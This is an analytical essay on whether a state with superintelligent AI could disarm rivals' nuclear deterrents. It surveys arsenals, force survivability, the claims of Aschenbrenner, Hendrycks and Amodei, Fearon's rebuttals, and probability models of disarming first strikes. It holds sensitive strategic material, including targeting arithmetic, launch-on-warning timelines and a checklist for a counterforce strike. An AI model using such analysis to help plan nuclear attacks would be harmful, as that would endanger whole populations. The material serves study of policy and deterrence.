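# Whether superhuman AI could nullify nuclear second-strike capability

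## What a second-strike capability is and how it could be lost

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two states can each do this to the other, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting its own ruin, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Some writers on artificial intelligence now claim that a state with a large enough lead in AI could eliminate every rival's second-strike capability, and with it the main check on its own power.

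Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something because it would require too great a sacrifice, might well fail, or would bring punishment that outweighs the gain. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, described second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. This ability depends more on whether warheads would survive an attack than on how many a state has. If a state keeps 1,000 warheads at four airfields, an enemy that knows the locations can destroy them all in the half hour or so that a missile needs to fly between continents. Those warheads don't deter an attack and may even invite one, since their owner has to use them early or lose them. A state with only 40 warheads on a submarine that nobody can find does have a deterrent,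 because an attacker could destroy every base and city in that country and still lose dozens of its own cities soon afterwards.

This is also why a weaker state can hold off a stronger one. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on any issue Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. His argument follows the strategists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that the outcome of disputes between nuclear-armed states depends less on strength than on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

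A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively is called a disarming first strike, or in older jargon a "splendid" one. Damage limitation aims only to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear forces can do. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it has long been US government policy, on the reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. He said most academic strategists see little point in it because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States.

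Four more terms come from AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress from AGI towards superintelligence, which reinforces itself because AI does the AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy complained that this last term conflates several things, and it helps to distinguish two of them, the ability to destroy a rival's weapons and the ability to make the rival obey.

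### How nuclear forces survive an attack

A missile silo is an armoured shaft in the ground. Satellites can photograph it, so its owner relies on hardness and numbers for protection. Each silo is a separate aim point, meaning a place or object that a strike must hit, and the attacker has to land a warhead very close to it. The United States keeps 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, each with a single warhead, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every US warhead it destroys there.

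A single missile with several independently targeted warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey of arsenals in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A government that fears losing its silos this way may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when it detects an incoming attack, before the warheads land. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide. China appears to be moving toward the same posture. The US Department of Defense believes that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes.

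Road-mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire missiles, and they rely on concealment instead of armour. Their crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find all of them deep inside enemy territory and hit them at nearly the same time as its other targets. Russia and China both rely on such launchers. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributed to politics on 80,000 Hours, saying that Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles driving past them on the highway.

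Most analysts regard submarines at sea as the most survivable nuclear forces, at least for the United States. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers have to listen for sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, the ocean distorts it on the way, and shipping adds more background noise every year. Builders also shape propellers, coat hulls and quieten machinery to minimise the sound a submarine gives off. Nuclear-powered submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, though some are always in maintenance. Each can carry 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda put the usual load at four or five warheads per missile, or 80 to 100 warheads on a fully loaded boat.

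Bombers sit in the open and are easy to destroy on the ground, so air forces protect them by spreading them out or getting them airborne. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed several of Russia's roughly 67 strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda count about 60 left, and satellite images showed Russia scattering many of its bombers to three other airfields that year.

These weapons are useless if nobody can order them to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, headquarters and communication links that a state uses to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and to transmit the order. In the United States it consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command posts. States protect NC3 mostly by duplicating its parts and partly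 by burying them. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

The leaders themselves might also be dead. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, described the authority to fire passing down the line of succession until it reaches some colonel whom nobody in the capital had in mind. Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders by having each missile submarine carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected that the national leadership was gone.

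All of this is expensive and needs constant renewal. Kristensen and Korda give several reasons why nuclear-armed states keep modernising, from ageing hardware to corporate lobbying. Perhaps the most important, they say, is that every one of these states prioritises keeping a secure second strike as its adversaries' capabilities improve.

### The nine arsenals

The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The first column of figures shows the military stockpile, which leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage.

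| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 ICBMs in silos and on road-mobile launchers; 13 missile submarines; about 60 bombers; many shorter-range weapons |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 ICBMs in silos; 14 missile submarines; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft, some in Europe; no road-mobile launchers |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Missiles in silos and on road-mobile launchers; 6 missile submarines; 20 bombers |
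| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; about 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines only |
| India | 190 | about 12 | Land-based missiles; 48 aircraft; 3 missile submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft; possibly cruise missiles on submarines |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |
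| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

These figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States used to declare their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and Britain and France have both stopped publishing figures. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated for 2026, matches these stockpile estimates for every state. The match is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because largely the same people produce both sets.

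Britain has the simplest posture of the nine nuclear-armed states, relying for now on four submarines alone. One is in overhaul at any time, and at least one is always on patrol with about 40 warheads aboard. After a surprise attack, those 40 might be all Britain had left to retaliate with. The government plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and take part in NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement from the early 2030s.

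China's posture is harder to assess. It has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States but a far smaller stockpile, and it stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the country's new silos. Public evidence does not show how many of those silos hold an armed missile on a given day. An attacker that didn't know which were empty would have to target them all. Storage, however, makes retaliation harder, because a warhead in a depot must be moved and mounted before it can be used, and the depot is also a target. India also keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Pakistan and Israel apparently store all of theirs.

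### Three ways to lose a second strike

On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described three ways a state could undermine a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy the rival's entire arsenal in a disarming first strike, which would require locating every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Or it could build missile defences strong enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to get a warhead through.

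Each route attacks a different stage of retaliation, and a simple product shows how they combine:

warheads that arrive = N × s × c × p

Here N is the number of warheads before the attack, s the share that survives it, c the share of the survivors that receives a valid order and launches, and p the share of launched warheads that gets past the defences. If any factor falls to zero, so does the result. An attacker can also reduce several factors at once, and reducing one may make it easier to reduce another. Winter-Levy suggested to 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack on NC3 could be useful even if it only delayed the response while the attacker hunted for submarines and mobile launchers.

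The factor c is less predictable than the other two. Destruction and interception remove warheads more or less one by one, but a severed command link can prevent a whole force from launching, and a standing instruction such as the British letter can still allow part of it to launch. An average value for c therefore doesn't show how widely the possible outcomes differ.

The factor N explains much of the difference between disarming North Korea and disarming Russia. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack destroyed 95 per cent of each country's warheads. North Korea would have three of its 60 left, and Russia would have about 90 deployed warheads left. If a missile defence then stopped half of what was launched, one or two North Korean warheads and about 45 Russian ones would get through. Winter-Levy made a similar distinction on 80,000 Hours, saying that a missile defence able to block North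 Korea's ICBMs would not be able to block Russia's.

Russia's force is also more varied than North Korea's. Russia spreads its weapons among silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, across a territory more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's. It keeps part of the force ready to launch at short notice and may still have Perimeter as a backup. An attacker would need to solve several unrelated problems at once, including destroying submarines at sea. North Korea has no operational submarine-launched missiles, and Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has produced a working warhead for an ICBM.

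That makes North Korea a smaller target, but not an easy one. Its weapons are all on land, but nobody outside the country seems to know how many launchers it has, and Kristensen and Korda leave the number blank for most of its missile types. They estimate that it has about 60 warheads but note that it may have enough fissile material for at least 90. An attacker could destroy every launcher on its list and still not know whether the list was complete. The medium-range missiles can reach South Korea and Japan, so if the attacker missed some launchers, American allies might suffer the retaliation before the United States did.

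## The claim that superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence

Whether an AI lead would let one state dominate the others depends largely on what happens to nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if AI undermined deterrence, the leading state could have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce. Several writers on AI think AI will undermine deterrence, or that nobody can rule this out.

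### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and defined it without reference to nuclear weapons. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines it as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is a demanding standard. On SIPRI's estimates for January 2026, the United States would have to disable about 5,500 warheads in six countries if it left Britain and France alone, while China would have to disable about 9,100 in eight.

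Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans, who could make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robots would also automate factory work, so the leading state could outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them. He thinks a lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in 1991, and would probably let the leading state destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively.

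Aschenbrenner describes several ways superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory, find the nuclear forces, sabotage them and cut them off from their leaders. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. There could also be technologies nobody has invented yet, such as a way to deactivate every warhead remotely. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. But he thinks a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's military before the leading side had built much hardware.

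*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which is overwhelming superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which rivals' nuclear weapons no longer deter the leader either. They suggest that AI could create a strategic monopoly by locating mobile launchers, making the ocean transparent so that submarines can't hide, greatly improving missile defence, or producing weapons that nobody has foreseen. They argue that this prospect will lead states to sabotage one another's AI projects.

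Their distinction is useful because much of the evidence for a monopoly supports only subnuclear dominance. Billions of drones and an enormous economy would help a state win almost any conventional war, but wouldn't by themselves enable it to find an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less certain than Aschenbrenner. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also imagined a century of scientific progress in about a decade, a future that Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* says might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he discusses whether an autocracy could conquer other countries with autonomous drones. He isn't totally sure that the threat of a nuclear response would deter such an attack, because powerful AI might find ways to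 detect and strike submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a list. Reconstructed, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives the leading state the means to find and destroy, or to block, nearly all of its rivals' nuclear weapons.
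2. It does so before the rivals can adapt.
3. The leading state's government trusts those means enough to stake the country on them.
4. It accepts the consequences of a strike, or can get what it wants without striking.
5. Therefore that state can dominate all the others.

Most of Aschenbrenner's case is about premise 1, which is a little easier to satisfy than it looks because strike and defence can make up for each other's failures. If an attack left Russia with about 90 deployed warheads and a missile defence stopped 95 per cent of those, only four or five would arrive. Pimpale likewise lists better defence as a reason an attacker could tolerate an imperfect strike.

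The intelligence explosion matters for Premise 2. During the Cold War, missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, but slowly enough for each side to respond, for instance by sending more of its weapons to sea. Aschenbrenner fears that one side would make decades of such advances within a few years. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that this would leave rivals helpless. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state without AGI has many countermeasures, including decoys, randomised movements and weapons hidden in advance near the attacker's cities.

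Aschenbrenner offers almost no support for premise 3. He says that the country leading in AI would easily win a war against a rival, but he doesn't explain how its president could know this before ordering an attack. Fearon thinks this would be very hard to know, since a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

Different writers support the two halves of Premise 4. Pimpale suggests that more precise guidance could reduce deaths from a strike enough to make it politically feasible. Aschenbrenner instead imagines coercion through the threat that drone swarms could instantly kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families.

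The conclusion requires all four premises to be true. As an illustration, someone who gave premise 1 a 70 per cent chance, and each later premise a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones were true, should put the chance of all four being true at about 24 per cent. The later estimates need to assume that the earlier premises are true because a lead large enough to make premise 1 true would probably make premise 2 more likely as well.

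The fourth premise also doesn't establish the conclusion, because removing a country's nuclear weapons doesn't make its government obey the leading state. Without nuclear weapons, China would still have 1.4 billion people and a large army, and the leading state would have to decide what to demand and how to enforce it. Proponents can reply that AI would also bring conventional superiority, which is plausible but requires an additional premise.

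### Three versions of different strength

Writers who worry about AI and nuclear deterrence can sound as if they agree while believing quite different things.

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that a sufficiently advanced state could disarm every rival. Pimpale treats this as a real possibility, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, but none of them calls it likely. Dominance over all other states would follow only from this version of the claim.

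A more modest view is that AI could make small arsenals vulnerable but not large ones. The believers all go further than this, and it is closer to what some sceptics would concede. Winter-Levy, for example, contrasted defence against North Korea's missiles with defence against Russia's. If the modest view is right, the consequences would be serious for North Korea and perhaps for Pakistan, but the United States and Russia would still deter each other. China is harder to classify, with about a seventh of Russia's stockpile and only some 34 warheads deployed. If its arsenal counts as small, even the modest view upsets the most important rivalry in AI; otherwise, little changes among the great powers. The classification matters especially for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because China is the nuclear-armed state they write about most.

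The weakest version of the claim is that AI will make governments doubt deterrents that may still work. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI-enhanced systems could reliably locate its submarines. Amodei also makes mainly this version of the claim. He adds that nuclear conflict could become less predictable if two governments disagree about whether a deterrent still works.

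Amodei also describes two ways around a deterrent that would leave every warhead intact. An attacker might use a drone swarm and bet that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war over something worse than a conventional attack but less terrible than a nuclear one. Or it might take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that a nuclear response was never clearly appropriate. Both concern the victim's willingness to retaliate, so better protection for submarines would not help with either. Fearon would reply, at least to the first, that a state facing conquest has an enormous stake in the outcome and can threaten limited nuclear use without launching everything.

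Even Fearon accepts part of the weakest version of the claim. He thinks AGI could improve a state's chances in a first strike, and he expects the state's rivals to respond with new weapons and postures that are costly and may be dangerous. In a Lawfare commentary on whether AGI will break nuclear deterrence, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib warn that states may turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it. One familiar option for a government that feared losing its missiles would be launch on warning.

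This version is the easiest to defend, but it supports a different conclusion. If several governments distrusted their deterrents, the world would be more dangerous, but no country would dominate. Evidence for this version also tends to appear first. A navy that demonstrated it could track one foreign submarine for a month would alarm the country that owned it, but would still be far from able to disarm that country.

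### The historical analogies

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, time to dig in, and at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, but he estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and destroying more than 3,000 tanks. The winning technology, which he stresses was not godlike, included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

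Other writers use analogies with wider gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Amodei has written of a war between humans and mice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, though he didn't discuss nuclear deterrents there.

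The loser could not destroy the winner's cities in any of these cases. The Aztecs could not reach Spain, nor could Iraq reach Washington. If Saddam Hussein had had 40 nuclear warheads on a submarine in the Atlantic, the coalition's tank sights would have worked just as well, but President Bush would have had to decide whether liberating Kuwait was worth risking several American cities.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired conventionally armed missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck launchers. Coalition aircraft hunted the launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. This hunt was the part of the war that most resembled a disarming strike, and the coalition did badly at it despite having better technology.

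Fearon's counterexample is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is minuscule by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, provided enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. The United States has thousands more warheads and has still failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon likens the contest in risk-taking that Schelling and Jervis described to an auction, and war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, a description that fits both the Gulf War and the conquest of Mexico.

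Aschenbrenner could correctly reply that relative military strength would again decide a war with a nuclear state that had lost its weapons. But the Gulf War is then an example of what happens after premise 1 has come true, and gives no reason to think that it will.

One of his comparisons is more relevant because it involves stopping missiles. He notes that when Iran launched about 300 missiles at Israel, Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of them. That leaves about three, which is a success when the warheads are conventional. If Russia launched all its deployed warheads, the same interception rate would let 18 nuclear weapons through.

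He also asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade, so that an army with horses and rifles would face tanks within a couple of years and nuclear missiles soon after. This conveys the speed he has in mind better than the Gulf War does. But the twentieth century also produced the missile submarine, which made nuclear arsenals much harder to destroy. Faster research can improve ways of hiding weapons as well as ways of finding them, and his argument depends on the leader benefiting from it while its rivals mostly don't.

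### Weapons that nobody has thought of

Proponents have a better argument than the analogies. If superintelligence produces a century's worth of inventions in a few years, any list of ways to disarm a nuclear power drawn up today may omit the one that matters, just as a general staff in 1900 would not have listed the atomic bomb among the ways it might lose a war. Showing that drones and satellites can't disarm Russia therefore doesn't show that nothing can. Aschenbrenner expects new kinds of weapon that we can't yet imagine, and Hendrycks and colleagues appeal to "unknown unknowns". Amodei says nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure but shouldn't assume that this will solve the problem, because nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI.

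Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He illustrates it with an imaginary exchange. If AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system through computer networks, the country should disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could get round that by brainwashing or blackmailing the operators or the country's leaders, Fearon admits that he has no answer, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. If AGI instead made missile defence perfect, rivals could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. To the suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling, he replies, "That would really be something."

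His serious point about policy is that if we may assume any capability the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many terrible threats and no way to protect against them. The only rational course would then be to destroy all research into such capabilities everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get superintelligence first, which the argument was originally meant to support, wouldn't make much sense either, because no system of accountability could make these powers safe, even in the hands of one's own government.

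I don't think any believer has to accept that last step. -

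## How close to perfect a disarming strike must be

An attacker who destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons could still face retaliation from the rest. Analysts can calculate the probability that a strike would leave none, but how many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question that American strategists have argued about since the 1960s.

### The chance that nothing survives

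Suppose an attacker must hit n aim points and has the same probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is pⁿ, and the expected number of survivors is n × (1 − p). With 100 aim points and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, an average of one aim point would survive, and the attacker would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

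| Chance of destroying each aim point | 20 aim points | 100 aim points | 300 aim points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one, which allows roughly one failure in 2,000 attempts.

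Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, did this sort of calculation for China, which then had about 20 missiles in silos that could reach American cities. They estimated that if US intelligence had found every silo, an American first strike would have had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all of these missiles. That implies a roughly 97 to 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, twenty times as many, and an attacker with equally good weapons would have at best a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Silos are also the easiest targets, because they don't move.

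An attacker can raise p by sending several warheads to each target. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have a 99.9 per cent chance, provided they fail independently. This uses up warheads quickly. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm its rivals while remaining safe from them. They assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aim points, which included airfields and other military sites as well as missiles. The United States now deploys 1,770 warheads, so it would have to take more than a thousand out of storage before launching an attack of that size. Pimpale notes that more accurate missiles could reduce the number needed.

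### Failures with a common cause

The table treats each failure as a separate piece of bad luck. In practice many could have the same cause. If the attacker has mistaken decoys for launchers, sending four warheads to each decoy doesn't help. If q is the chance of some shared mistake that would ruin the strike, the chance of complete success is:

(1 − q) × pⁿ

When q is 5 per cent, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95 per cent, however good each weapon is. The attacker with 100 aim points and a p of 0.9995 has a 90 per cent chance, instead of the 95 per cent it would have if q were zero.

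Correlation between failures doesn't always hurt the attacker. If a p of 99 per cent already accounts for every shared risk, correlation makes a perfect strike more likely. In the extreme case, where 100 attacks either all work or all fail, the chance of leaving no survivors is 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the attacks are independent, but there is also a 1 per cent chance of leaving all 100. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances because planners are likely to get p from weapons tests, which measure how often a missile hits a known target but not how often intelligence officers have the wrong target.

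James Wirtz of the US Naval Postgraduate School made a related criticism of Lieber and Press in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007). Their model placed Russia's submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. It also assumed that Russia would not launch before the first American warheads landed. Wirtz argued that these assumptions predetermined the result. If the assumption about launching were wrong, that single mistake might let hundreds of missiles leave their silos. Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics had questioned their finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. This overstates their case, since Wirtz had said that their result did not correspond to reality.

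Aim points also differ in how many warheads would survive a miss. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, about twice the usual American load. If a country had 99 silos with one warhead each and one submarine with 90, an attacker that destroyed every silo but missed the submarine would have hit 99 per cent of its aim points and left almost half the warheads. Britain is the extreme case, since a surprise attack might leave it with either one submarine's full load or nothing.

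### Six requirements at once

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that the attacker must achieve simultaneously:

1. Prevent the enemy from launching on warning, by using weapons that arrive quickly or by disabling the warning system.
2. Track every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find the mobile launchers and follow them long enough to hit them.
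4. Destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons.

The attacks on silos, mobile launchers and submarines must happen at the same time, because any one of them would alert the crews of the others. If a navy took a week to sink Russia's submarines, Russia could use that time to disperse its mobile launchers and decide whether to fire. Missile defence comes afterwards, to intercept any surviving missiles that are launched. The taboo against such a strike is not a technical problem, because a leader would still have to decide to order it, however good the weapons were.

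Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because they are expensive to meet, not physically impossible. He expects AI to reduce the cost. Even if each weapon and sensor became cheaper, the attacker would still have to make all of them work within the same few minutes.

To launch on warning, a state must get its missiles away before the incoming warheads hit them. Sensors must detect the attack, operators must pass the information to the leaders, and the leaders must work out what is happening and who is responsible. They must then send authorisation and codes to the crews, who launch the missiles, and the missiles need time to fly clear. An attacker who delays any one of these steps long enough can destroy the missiles on the ground.

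An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, which may be long enough for the enemy to assess the attack and retaliate. A missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast could reach even targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about 10 minutes. Pimpale thinks that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. If he is right, submarine missiles could land before the order was given, but they would have to hit most of the urgent targets, because any ICBMs that landed 20 minutes later would face an enemy who already knew about the attack. In Lieber and Press's scenario, submarine missiles hit the garrisons and airfields, while a mixture of submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers struck the silos and ICBMs followed a few minutes later. Wirtz pointed out that they had left Russia's command posts off the target list and that American bombers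 might fly several sorties. The surviving Russian commanders could improvise a retaliation while those sorties were under way.

The attacker's chances are best in peacetime, when most launchers are in known garrisons and only a few submarines are hard to find. Lantis and colleagues include Wirtz's objection that nobody has a strong enough motive for such a gamble in peacetime, and that in a crisis, when someone might, both sides would probably put their forces on alert. Sending a few trucks into the countryside and a few submarines to sea can undo years of the attacker's planning. China would have more trouble dispersing its forces than Russia would. Glaser and Fetter describe how its crews would have to move warheads by road or rail from storage sites to the missiles, which might give the United States both a warning and a chance to strike depots, bridges and tunnels before the force had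 dispersed.

### How much damage is unacceptable

In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first set the requirement at killing 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry, and later reduced it to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says he used such figures in his annual statements to Congress.

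The precision of this threshold is misleading. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would meet it and that more would add little damage, because the first ones would already have hit the most valuable targets. Glaser and Fetter explain that the threshold came largely from these diminishing returns rather than from any study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. The calculation also left out fires. Later estimates that included them found that about 70 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 per cent of the Soviet population, and that 40 could kill 20 per cent of Americans.

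McNamara could use a threshold as high as a fifth of the population because he was trying to show that neither side could escape devastation. If the United States couldn't keep its losses below a fifth, it couldn't keep them below a hundredth either. The same threshold is far too high for planning a first strike, because a plan that lost 15 per cent of Americans would pass, and no president would call that a success.

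McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought real leaders would tolerate much less damage. In a passage Glaser and Fetter quote, he wrote that leaders would recognise a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

### Losing two cities or twenty

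Bundy's position suggests that a few surviving warheads deter about as well as many. Robert Jervis developed the underlying theory, usually called the nuclear revolution, which holds that targeting the enemy's forces largely loses its purpose once both sides can devastate each other. Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, went further in his letter on Lieber and Press, writing that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough for a second strike and that it hardly matters whether a victim can retaliate with one weapon or a hundred.

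Supporters of damage limitation object that this ignores enormous differences in death toll. In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange by Green, Long and colleagues (2017), Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University argued that there is no threshold beyond which saving lives stops mattering, and that any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making arsenals easier to find and destroy, and that the United States should improve its ability to do so.

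Brendan Green and Austin Long added that if a crisis is a contest in risk-taking, a state with some chance of surviving a nuclear war as a functioning society can push further than one with none. Its advantage need not be certain, as long as its opponent believes it might gamble. Glaser and Fetter accepted this logic in their reply but thought the effect would be small if the stronger side still expected terrible losses.

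Glaser and Fetter replied to Kroenig that preparing to limit damage could make a war more likely, by worsening relations and giving both sides a reason to fire early. Preparations that would cut American deaths in an all-out war from 100 million to 80 million would still increase expected deaths if they raised the probability of that war by more than a quarter, for example from 1 per cent to more than 1.25 per cent. Glaser and Fetter also doubted that saving people who would then face famine and disease was worth hundreds of billions of dollars per decade, although they thought the investment could make sense against small arsenals.

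Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which decision the leader faces. Glaser and Fetter distinguish a leader considering an action that might provoke nuclear retaliation from one who believes an enemy may be about to launch anyway. The first leader can choose peace, so losing even one city is usually unacceptable. The second is choosing between possibly suffering a full attack and definitely suffering a weakened one, and might reasonably prefer losing ten cities to risking a hundred.

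American officials have confused limiting the damage from retaliation with removing the deterrent. In 1968 the secretary of defense told President Johnson in a memorandum that if a first strike and missile defences could reduce American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths that he wouldn't do at the risk of 120 million, and it is hard to think of anything.

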